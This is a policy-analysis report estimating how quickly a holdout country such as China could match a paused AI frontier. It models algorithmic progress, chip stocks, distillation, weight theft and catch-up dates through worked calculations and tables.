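*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. Company-specific techniques contributed about as much to the 50-fold fall as shared progress did.

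The largest of these gains may not apply to a holdout. They were for reaching a modest score of 15%, after correcting for guesses, whereas GPT-4.5 scored 85%. A paused frontier would be at the top of the scale when the pause began, where nobody would have had time to find ways to use less compute. At MIRI's three highest scores with a usable trend, the compute needed fell 2-, 11- and 6-fold a year, but each trend rests on two models released less than two months apart. Some past catch-up also came from copying stronger models, which would be harder once the leader had stopped.

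### Why progress may depend on scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives evidence against this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In an example Epoch AI takes from the paper, a modern Transformer needs 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

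The change from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The gain averages about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. The paper's experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The paper also leaves out later stages of training.

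If this pattern holds, the holdout could do worse than past rates suggest. It already uses the Transformer and can't gain from adopting it again. The leaders also got some of their measured progress by using known methods in larger runs, whereas the holdout would be trying to reach the target with ever smaller runs. The requirement could also barely change for several years and then drop sharply after one discovery.

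Better data could be an exception. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold between them. Ho doubts that changes in algorithms could explain that much and thinks most of the gain came from data. Developers now filter their training text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and pay heavily for human-made data and practice tasks. A holdout could hire people for much of this work, so its progress on data might depend less on chips.

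### Research with fewer chips

Every measured rate of algorithmic progress comes from a period when research was expanding quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Developers everywhere also learned from each other's published work. If the coalition banned AI research as well as training, the holdout would have no new work from coalition developers to learn from. Its chip stock would also grow more slowly than the world's did.

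How much this matters depends on whether research relies more on people or on chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that both OpenAI and Chinese companies spend most of their R&D compute on experiments. But this doesn't prove that research needs that many chips, since a company with plenty of them will use them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how easily labour can replace research compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a holdout could make up for scarce chips with more researchers. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour can replace almost no compute, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The data aren't sufficient to tell which model is right. One of the GPT-4.5 engineers supports the second view, saying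 that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. But Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

A rough calculation shows what slower growth could do. Cunningham and colleagues measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If q is the factor by which effort grows each year, the return is

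r = ln(a) / ln(q)

and a developer whose effort grows by a different factor should eventually see efficiency improve by q^r a year. Suppose effort grew about threefold a year in the past. The table uses the average growth of China's chip stock from 2026 to 2032 as a stand-in for the holdout's research effort, which is 1.3-fold a year on the low path, 1.6-fold on the middle path and 1.9-fold on the high path.

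| Past yearly progress | Return (r) | Holdout, low path | Holdout, middle path | Holdout, high path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 20-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

The holdout on the middle path would end up with less than fourfold progress a year, even if past progress was 20-fold a year. The slowdown wouldn't be immediate, because the formula describes a steady state that could take years to reach. A holdout could also recruit researchers faster than it made chips. But the table doesn't account for losing the coalition's research, which would reduce effort from the first day.

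Experiments would also compete with the final run for chips. If the holdout put half the national stock into one run, that run would finish sooner, but the methods for the next one would improve more slowly.

### Research by the holdout's own models

AI models could do some of the missing research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Code is only part of research, however.

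In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in people or chips if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, based on reports of how much the tools help engineers, and they think this gain has been rising.

At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. With constant returns, a loop of that strength would eventually multiply the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Efficiency that had been growing 1.6-fold a year, the middle path's lowest figure in the table, would then grow about 3.2-fold a year.

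A holdout would probably get less than this, at least at first. Its models would start behind the coalition's, and running thousands of copies as researchers would take chips from experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, faster thinking would help little without those experiments. Epoch also argues that even millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. The help would grow as the holdout approached the frontier, so AI-assisted research is more likely to shorten the last part of the catch-up than the first.

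### A range for the catch-up calculation

For a holdout working alone, a reasonable estimate is that the compute needed to match the paused frontier would fall 1.5- to 6-fold a year, with threefold as the central value. Copying from the leader would reduce it further.

The low value fits a holdout whose chip stock grows slowly and whose research depends on large experiments. At that rate, the middle target would still be 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. A threefold rate is near the upper end of the middle path in the table. It allows for some help from AI and for progress that slows only gradually, and its match with the 2024 estimate is largely a coincidence. A sixfold rate requires fast growth in chips together with high past returns, or a strong contribution from AI researchers. Rates of 16- to 60-fold seem too high to sustain for several years, since they come from a short period in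 which followers could learn from leaders who were still advancing.

The evidence for this range is weak. Nobody has measured algorithmic progress in a country cut off from the leading labs, and the estimates of past rates and of returns to research could both be wrong by large factors. The uncertainty also compounds, so after three years the compute requirement at the slow end of the range is 64 times the requirement at the fast end.

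## Copying from a leader that has stopped

The estimate of threefold progress a year is for a holdout working alone, which Chinese developers have never had to do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what those developers could achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The second category includes training on the outputs of American models, buying the same training tasks as American developers, espionage and smuggled chips.

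A pause would stop the supply of new material, but the existing models would remain, along with everything people had learned from building them. A holdout that only wants to match those models doesn't need anything newer.

### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the responses. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts (CNAS, 2026). The method saves the most where the strong model learned by expensive trial and error, because the weaker one can copy the solutions without searching for them. DeepSeek's small model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

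Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its Claude models in five months of 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, reports that one of the accused firms, MiniMax, moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. SCSP cautions that these figures are allegations by the targeted companies. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3.

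After a freeze, no better models would appear for the holdout to learn from, but it could keep collecting answers from the existing ones for as long as the coalition sold access to them. Answers it had already collected would also stay useful. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it, according to a translation in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Difficulty surpassing the copied model is a serious drawback in a race, but not for a holdout trying to match a frontier that has stopped.

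Distillation can't replace all of training. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques. If distillation replaced half of a programme's compute and saved nothing else, the holdout would need half as much compute. To cut the requirement to a quarter, distillation would have to replace three-quarters of the total.

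The coalition could also restrict access. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

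Neither company has blocked every way to copy its models. Chinese resellers offer Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, customers can see the actions a model takes, because tools for editing files and running tests usually work on the customer's own machine. A Chinese lab can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with its own reinforcement learning. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is where Chinese labs have gained most from drafting behind the leaders.

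### Methods and practice tasks

Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers changing jobs, and sometimes a rival can reconstruct them from public hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that other labs learn from a breakthrough which problems are worth their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs likewise built similar models.

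A pause can't take this knowledge back. It would stop new breakthroughs, but those matter less for a fixed target because the frozen models already show what is possible. Methods that only the leading labs know could still leak, especially if a research ban left their staff with little to do and foreign employers offered them good jobs. In a race, the leaders replace leaked secrets with new ones, but during a pause they wouldn't, so each leak would leave the holdout with less to discover for itself.

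Labs also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Frontier labs pay extra for the newest ones, and according to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer them to more customers months later at much lower prices. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, one of two identical labs waits a few months, pays a tenth as much, and gets the same training results.

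If coalition labs stopped training, they would have little reason to order new environments. The holdout could still use any it had bought, and unless the coalition banned sales, it could buy more of those used to train the frozen models. After that, it would have to pay its own specialists to write new tasks, which takes money and skilled people but few chips.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with its code they are enough to run it. A holdout that stole the weights of the best frozen model would match the frontier as soon as it got the copy working, so its catch-up time would be close to zero, however few chips it could make.

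A stolen model's weights need not be a large file. The weights Moonshot publicly released for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The developers of one widely used serving program recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run the model, and more for heavy traffic. A bigger frontier model would need more storage and more chips, but China's existing stock of chips could run many copies. China would still lack the coalition's capacity to serve hundreds of millions of users.

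AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* defends a scenario in which China steals American weights and algorithmic secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028, because the Americans have much more compute and keep building better models. During a pause, a stolen frontier model would remain at the frontier until someone resumed training. A state outside the pause could also train the stolen model further.

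No reliable public estimate exists for the chance of such a theft. With an invented chance of 10% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years would be 41%. A pause could make theft harder, because the coalition would be guarding a small, fixed set of models and could use the time to improve security, for instance by moving unreleased weights off networked machines. One theft could make years of chip forecasts irrelevant, so it is better to treat theft as a separate scenario than to average it into the catch-up date.

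### How much copying has been worth

ChinaTalk makes the most direct attempt to estimate how Chinese AI would fare without American help. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese AI lags American AI by seven months on average, then tries to work out how many months to add if Chinese labs could no longer benefit from following American ones. It relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips Chinese labs rent abroad.

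IFP expects that advantage to give a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation closes half of that lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following.

IFP's figures also imply that distillation has helped Chinese labs about as much as having four times as many chips. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, and the 6.5 months from distillation equal about two doublings.

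One weakness of IFP's estimate is that it leaves little room for help from published methods, cheap training environments or espionage. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from a 13-month lead without drafting leaves almost exactly the lag that Epoch measures. If these other sources did help, either distillation saves less time than IFP thinks or the lead without any drafting would be more than 13 months. ChinaTalk leans towards a longer lead and suspects that drafting as a whole saves somewhat more than 6.5 months. It also thinks American labs are another two months ahead because they keep their best models internal for longer, which would take the total past 15 months.

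ChinaTalk applies these numbers to two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States restricts what its labs can use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so by IFP's conversion, halving a lab's compute would set it back only about three months.

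In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs keep building models but wait longer to release them. If copying American models saves China six months and American labs hold each model back for an extra six, Chinese labs get each new model to copy about six months later. The true gap might stay the same or widen.

American progress continues in both scenarios, so the results don't carry over directly to a complete pause. The 13 to 14 months are how far behind Chinese labs would be in a continuing race, with rented and smuggled chips still available, not how long they would take to catch up. During a pause, a holdout would lose much of that hardware, but the frontier it was trying to match would not advance.

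ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on the value of distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a lot. For example, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper puts the current gap at three to six months, so doubling it would mean a lag of up to a year.

Others think such estimates give distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start on reasoning, but disputes that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress or that progress would slow substantially without it. Chan (2026) testified to Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to the original research that Chinese labs publish.

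Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that developers mostly use the stronger model to process and refine data they already have, which many different models can do. A count of messages is therefore a poor measure of how much the resulting model improved. *America First* calls for a measure of how much of each non-American release derives from American models, but nobody has produced one.

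Chinese labs probably get some benefit from copying, since they began to miss deadlines when access tightened in late 2026. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but didn't. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). However, the report relies on anonymous sources. A new US rule also restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres in the same month, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

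### How quickly China matched earlier models

Any past American model is a fixed target, so the time China took to match it gives a rough check on catch-up estimates. Epoch AI measures China's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and has found that it ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. If the lag never exceeded 14 months, a Chinese model must have matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, by about May 2024.

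The date when a Chinese model matched o1, released in December 2024, is less certain. SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart puts the American frontier at about 142 in January 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 about three points below it. By November 2025, the best Chinese model was about nine points behind the leader. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 a month later, so the Chinese model was probably close to o1's level.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculates a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, a newer model. That is just above the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026, and therefore also above that of GPT-5.

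| American model | Released | Chinese model at the same level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | By about May 2024 | At most 14 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Probably by about November 2025 | About 11 months or less |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | By July 2026 | At most 11 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | By July 2026 | At most 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Forecast for December 2026 to March 2027 | 9 to 11 months |

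The last row is a projection. scaling01 estimates a score of 161 for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners, and extends the trend in Chinese scores, which reaches 161 in March 2027. The 90% interval runs from about nine to 14 months after Mythos Preview's release. Separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu reach 161 in late December 2026.

The projection also shows why a lag can be shorter than a catch-up time. The American frontier was at K3's level about five months before K3 appeared. But the American score rose sharply in just the two months between GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview. If the frontier froze at Mythos Preview, a holdout would have to make up that whole jump, however recently the leader had made it.

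Chinese labs matched these models without matching their training compute. DeepSeek-R1 was well past GPT-4's level in January 2025 and took about a fifth as much compute. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's first large run used about a twentieth of the compute behind Grok 4, which performed about as well as GPT-5. The estimate leaves out K3's later training, so the full difference is smaller. Still, a Chinese model overtook Grok 4 before China had completed a run as large, so a forecast based on when China would complete one would have been too late.

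Other measures also put the lag at months. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. That is in line with Epoch's four-month estimate for open models, according to Tom's Hardware.

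The measured gap depends heavily on the test, though. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 puts K3 only about a month and a half behind. But Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he suggested Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to.

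The historical check can't show how a cut-off holdout would perform. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, and Moonshot prefers to rent computing power overseas. In the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The leader was also still advancing, so the earlier labs could query its new models and copy its new methods while they worked towards the old target.

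The times in the table are therefore probably too short for a holdout with only its own chips. They could still be realistic for the first months of a pause, when the holdout would have its existing hardware, a collection of outputs from American models and perhaps a nearly finished model of its own. The lag may already have been growing in late 2026, before any pause. Ahmed reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

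### Counting copying only once

Past rates of catch-up progress, such as MIRI's median of 16-fold a year, already include some copying. An analyst who uses that rate and then cuts the target fourfold for distillation counts some of the same help twice. If the holdout's chip stock also grows 1.6-fold a year, the extra cut brings the catch-up date forward by

ln(4) / ln(1.6 × 16) ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months.

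Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from China's measured lag of seven months would be a similar mistake. That lag already reflects years of distillation, so the subtraction would almost erase the gap without any new progress. An analyst can add the 6.5 months to the lag, as ChinaTalk does, to estimate how far behind China would be on its own.

The range of 1.5- to 6-fold a year for a holdout working alone leaves out copying from the leader, so an estimate based on it can allow for copying separately. If the holdout keeps its access to the frozen models, IFP's figures suggest dividing the compute target by up to four, which would lower the middle target from 5 × 10²⁷ to as little as 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The divisor would be two if distillation replaced only half of the training compute, and closer to one if the coalition withdrew its models before the holdout had collected much from them.

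This reduction should apply once, not every year, because copying from the frozen models would not become more effective over time. Even a single reduction may overstate the savings when research is also reducing the compute that training needs. For example, a more efficient reinforcement learning method saves little compute for a holdout that has already copied the results of someone else's reinforcement learning.

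## Calculating the catch-up date

The holdout can begin a matching run as soon as its chips can do as much training as the target still requires. The chips' capacity grows as factories add to the stock, and the requirement falls as methods improve. The analyst therefore looks for the first time T at which

S(T) · f · v · u · D ≥ F0 / a^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Years since the pause began | To be found |
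| S(T) | National chip stock, in H100e | Middle path, 1.9 million at the start |
| f | Share of the stock in the run | 25% |
| v | Rated 16-bit speed of one H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second |
| u | Utilisation | 30% |
| D | Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds |
| F0 | Training compute of the target at the start | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| a | Yearly improvement in algorithms | 3-fold |

The catch-up time is T plus nine months, because the holdout still has to install the chips and make the model. Delivering, connecting and testing the chips after they leave the factory might take three months. The training run takes another 100 days. The target already includes the compute for reinforcement learning, but some post-training and testing can only happen at the end, so the calculation includes a little under three months for that.

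Installation could easily take longer. In an estimate for ChinaTalk, Corvino assumes that only a fifth of China's chips are active at any moment, partly because many are still in transit or in clusters that are just starting up. But researchers would keep improving their methods while engineers installed the chips, so adding the full three months makes the central date about two months too late.

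### One case, line by line

Suppose the pause begins on 1 January 2027. Every catch-up time below is this report's own arithmetic, except where the text names a source, and is conditional on a pause that no government has agreed to. With the central values, the calculation has seven steps:

1. One H100e performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.56 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.
2. The target would therefore take 5 × 10²⁷ / 2.56 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.95 million H100e at the start of the pause.
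3. If the run gets a quarter of the national stock, the stock has to be four times as large, or 7.8 million H100e.
4. China has 1.91 million H100e of its own chips on that date, so the stock is too small by a factor of 4.08.
5. During 2027 the stock grows 1.53-fold, to 2.92 million, and better algorithms cut the requirement threefold. Together they would close a gap of 1.53 × 3 ≈ 4.58-fold in a year.
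6. The run can start after T = ln(4.08) / ln(4.58) ≈ 0.92 years, in early December 2027.
7. Nine more months bring the finished model to early September 2028, 20 months after the pause began.

Putting T back into the inequality confirms the result. By early December the stock is about 2.83 million H100e, and a quarter of it can perform 1.81 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The requirement has fallen to 5 × 10²⁷ / 3^0.923, which is also 1.81 × 10²⁷.

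That run would use about 707,000 H100e, or 1.4 million Ascend 950DTs, enough to fill almost nine data centres the size of Horinger. It would use roughly 180 times the training compute of LongCat-2.0, the largest documented run on Chinese chips. The calculation assumes that having enough hardware is sufficient for this jump, although nobody has shown that Huawei's network and software can support a run that large.

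### Three targets and three output paths

The table repeats the calculation for all three targets and output paths, assuming that the stock grows by a steady percentage within each year. The strict columns count only chips from Chinese designers. The actual-stock columns add the Nvidia and AMD chips already in China, about 1 million H100e at the start of the pause, and retire 10% of them each year. Neither case includes chips rented abroad.

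| Years from the start of the pause to a finished model | Strict, a = 1 | Strict, a = 3 | Strict, a = 6 | Actual stock, a = 1 | Actual stock, a = 3 | Actual stock, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, any path | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, low path | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, middle path | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, high path | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
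| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, low path | Over 7 | 3.5 | 2.6 | Over 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, middle path | Over 7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Over 7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, high path | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The lowest target, Grok 4's training compute, needs a stock of 780,000 H100e at a 25% share. China already has more than that, so the run could start on the first day and the only delay would be the nine months of work. If the frontier at the start of the pause took only that much compute to match, no plausible limit on later chip production would make much difference.

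For the middle target, the catch-up date depends heavily on whether algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the three output paths give dates within about four months of each other, because the run starts before the paths have had time to diverge. If they don't improve, the low path takes 3.7 years longer than the high one. The a = 1 columns show a limiting case, since they would require every Chinese lab to stop finding better methods for years.

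China's foreign chips bring the catch-up date forward by four months at most, because they would raise the starting stock by half, while a year of threefold progress in algorithms has the same effect as tripling it. They could also help in ways that an H100e count doesn't measure, since a training run on Nvidia chips would avoid many of the problems with Huawei's software. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

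The stock of foreign chips could also grow just before a pause. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that many Nvidia H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and that Beijing has in effect blocked their import but could let some through.

### The same case with a moving frontier

The next case assumes that the leaders don't pause and their largest runs keep growing fivefold a year. Everyone uses the same methods, so better algorithms help both sides equally and, as Epoch AI puts it, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. The table uses the central values to show the national stock the holdout would need to start a matching run.

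| Start of year | Holdout's stock (million H100e) | Stock needed, frozen frontier | Stock needed, moving frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 39 |
| 2029 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 195 |
| 2030 | 7.7 | 0.29 | 975 |

The holdout has the same chips whether or not the frontier is frozen. By the start of 2028, it has more than enough of them to match a frozen frontier. If the frontier keeps moving, the holdout's stock is too small by a factor of four in 2027 and by a factor of 127 in 2030.

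The result hardly improves if the holdout makes threefold progress in algorithms each year while the leaders make none. The stock it needs then grows 1.67-fold (5/3) a year. Its actual stock on the middle path grows at about the same rate, so the stock it needs remains between four and just over five times its actual stock through the end of 2032.

The calculation leaves out foreign chips, rented chips and copying, which have helped Chinese labs stay much closer to the frontier than it would predict.

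### When the gap never closes

A stock of chips doesn't grow forever if production stays constant. Suppose China makes q chips a year and each one lasts L years. After L years, the oldest chips retire as fast as new ones arrive, and the stock levels off at

S = q · L

If q is 1 million H100e a year, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, and chips last five years, the stock never exceeds 5 million H100e. A quarter of that stock can perform

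5 × 10⁶ × 0.25 × 2.56 × 10²¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

in 100 days. That is less than two-thirds of the middle target, so without some other change the holdout could wait indefinitely and never start the run.

However, small changes would get the holdout past this ceiling. It could give the run 39% of its chips instead of 25%, or train for 156 days instead of 100. Algorithms that cut the requirement by a factor of 1.56 would also be enough. That would take 13 months at 1.5-fold progress a year, and less than five years even at 10% a year. The highest target would be harder to reach, because the same stock of chips is too small by a factor of almost 16. Closing that gap through algorithms alone would take 2.5 years at threefold progress a year and 6.8 years at 1.5-fold.

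Longer-lasting chips raise the ceiling on the stock but don't necessarily help soon. In the earlier stock tables, 10% of older chips are retired each year, giving an average life of ten years and a ceiling of 10 million H100e, which is above the 7.8 million needed for the middle target. But starting from 1.9 million, with a million produced each year, the stock would take about 12 years to reach 7.8 million, because retirements offset a growing share of each year's production.

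A coalition might try to shrink the stock, for example by cutting off servicing for China's DUV machines. Algorithms could still close the gap if they improved faster than the stock shrank. If the stock fell by 20% a year, algorithms would have to improve by 25% a year (1/0.8 = 1.25) just to offset the loss. With slower progress, the holdout would fall further from the target each year. Hardware controls therefore block the catch-up permanently only if the holdout's research has almost stopped too.

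### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their central values. With every input at its central value, catching up takes 1.7 years. The ranges come from the evidence in earlier sections, but the central share, a quarter of the stock, is a guess between today's fragmented industry and a national project.

| Input | Values, fastest to slowest | Catch-up time (years) | Difference (years) |
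|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.8 to 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Share of stock in the run | 50% to 5% | 1.2 to 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Yearly progress in algorithms | 6-fold to 1.5-fold | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Copying from frozen models | Cuts the target fourfold, or not at all | 0.8 to 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Speed achieved | 8-bit training at 30% to 16-bit at 20% | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Chip output | High to low path | 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.4 |
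| Starting stock | Actual to strict | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Length of run | 300 to 100 days | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Yearly loss of older chips | 10% to 25% | 1.7 to 1.8 | 0.1 |

The compute target matters most because its plausible values differ by a factor of 100, whereas the other inputs rarely vary by more than a factor of ten. Uncertainty about the target is also the easiest for the coalition to reduce, because American labs know how much compute they used for their best models and only outsiders have to extrapolate.

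The share of the stock comes second. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still train competitive models because it can put enough of its limited compute into high-priority projects. Concentrating compute this way leaves fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less capacity to serve them. A holdout that cared only about matching one frozen model could accept those limits, so 5% is probably too low for a determined government. But a share of 50% would probably slow the holdout's research, so the values in the table that give the fastest catch-up may not be possible together.

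Copying would bring the catch-up date forward by almost a year in the central case. It would cut the stock needed for the run fourfold, from 7.8 million to 1.95 million H100e, almost exactly what China would have on the first day. However, some of that saving could overlap with the gains from better methods.

A longer training run would bring the catch-up date forward slightly. A 300-day run could start about eight and a half months earlier than a 100-day run, but it would take six and a half months longer, so it would finish only two months sooner.

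Chip output is near the bottom of the ranking, although analysts put a lot of effort into estimating it. In the central case, using one of the lowest published estimates for 2026 and leaving later years unchanged would delay the finished model by only one and a half to two and a half months. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites this estimate from IFP, which is that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the earlier B200, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, well under half of Epoch's 880,000.

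This ranking depends on the central case. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, catch-up times would range from 2.1 to 3.0 years across the output paths. With no algorithmic progress, they would range from 2.8 to 6.5 years. Chip output therefore matters most when research is slow. A coalition that stopped methods and model outputs from reaching the holdout would also make its chip controls more effective.

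### Why some estimates are in months and others in years

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Others conclude that China is many years from catching up. Much of the disagreement arises because people measure the same gap in different units.

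In the worked case, the holdout starts with about a quarter of the chips it needs. If the leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold, the frontier's level rises 15-fold a year and covers a fourfold gap in ln(4.08) / ln(15) ≈ 0.52 years. An observer could therefore correctly describe the holdout as about six months behind. But the holdout's own level rises only 4.6-fold a year, so it needs 11 months to close the same gap and nine more to produce the model, a total of 20 months.

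The central estimate of six months is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measures from test scores. This is only weak evidence that the central case isn't wildly wrong, because the two figures would no longer match if the assumed share were 5% or 50%. Epoch AI's measure also compares finished models, whereas the calculation compares training runs each side could start.

In scaling01's terms, the measured lag is a backward-looking gap and the catch-up time is a forward-looking one. The 11-month forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview is forward-looking, but it extends a trend that Chinese labs set while they could use foreign chips and learn from new American models. An isolated holdout would probably take longer.

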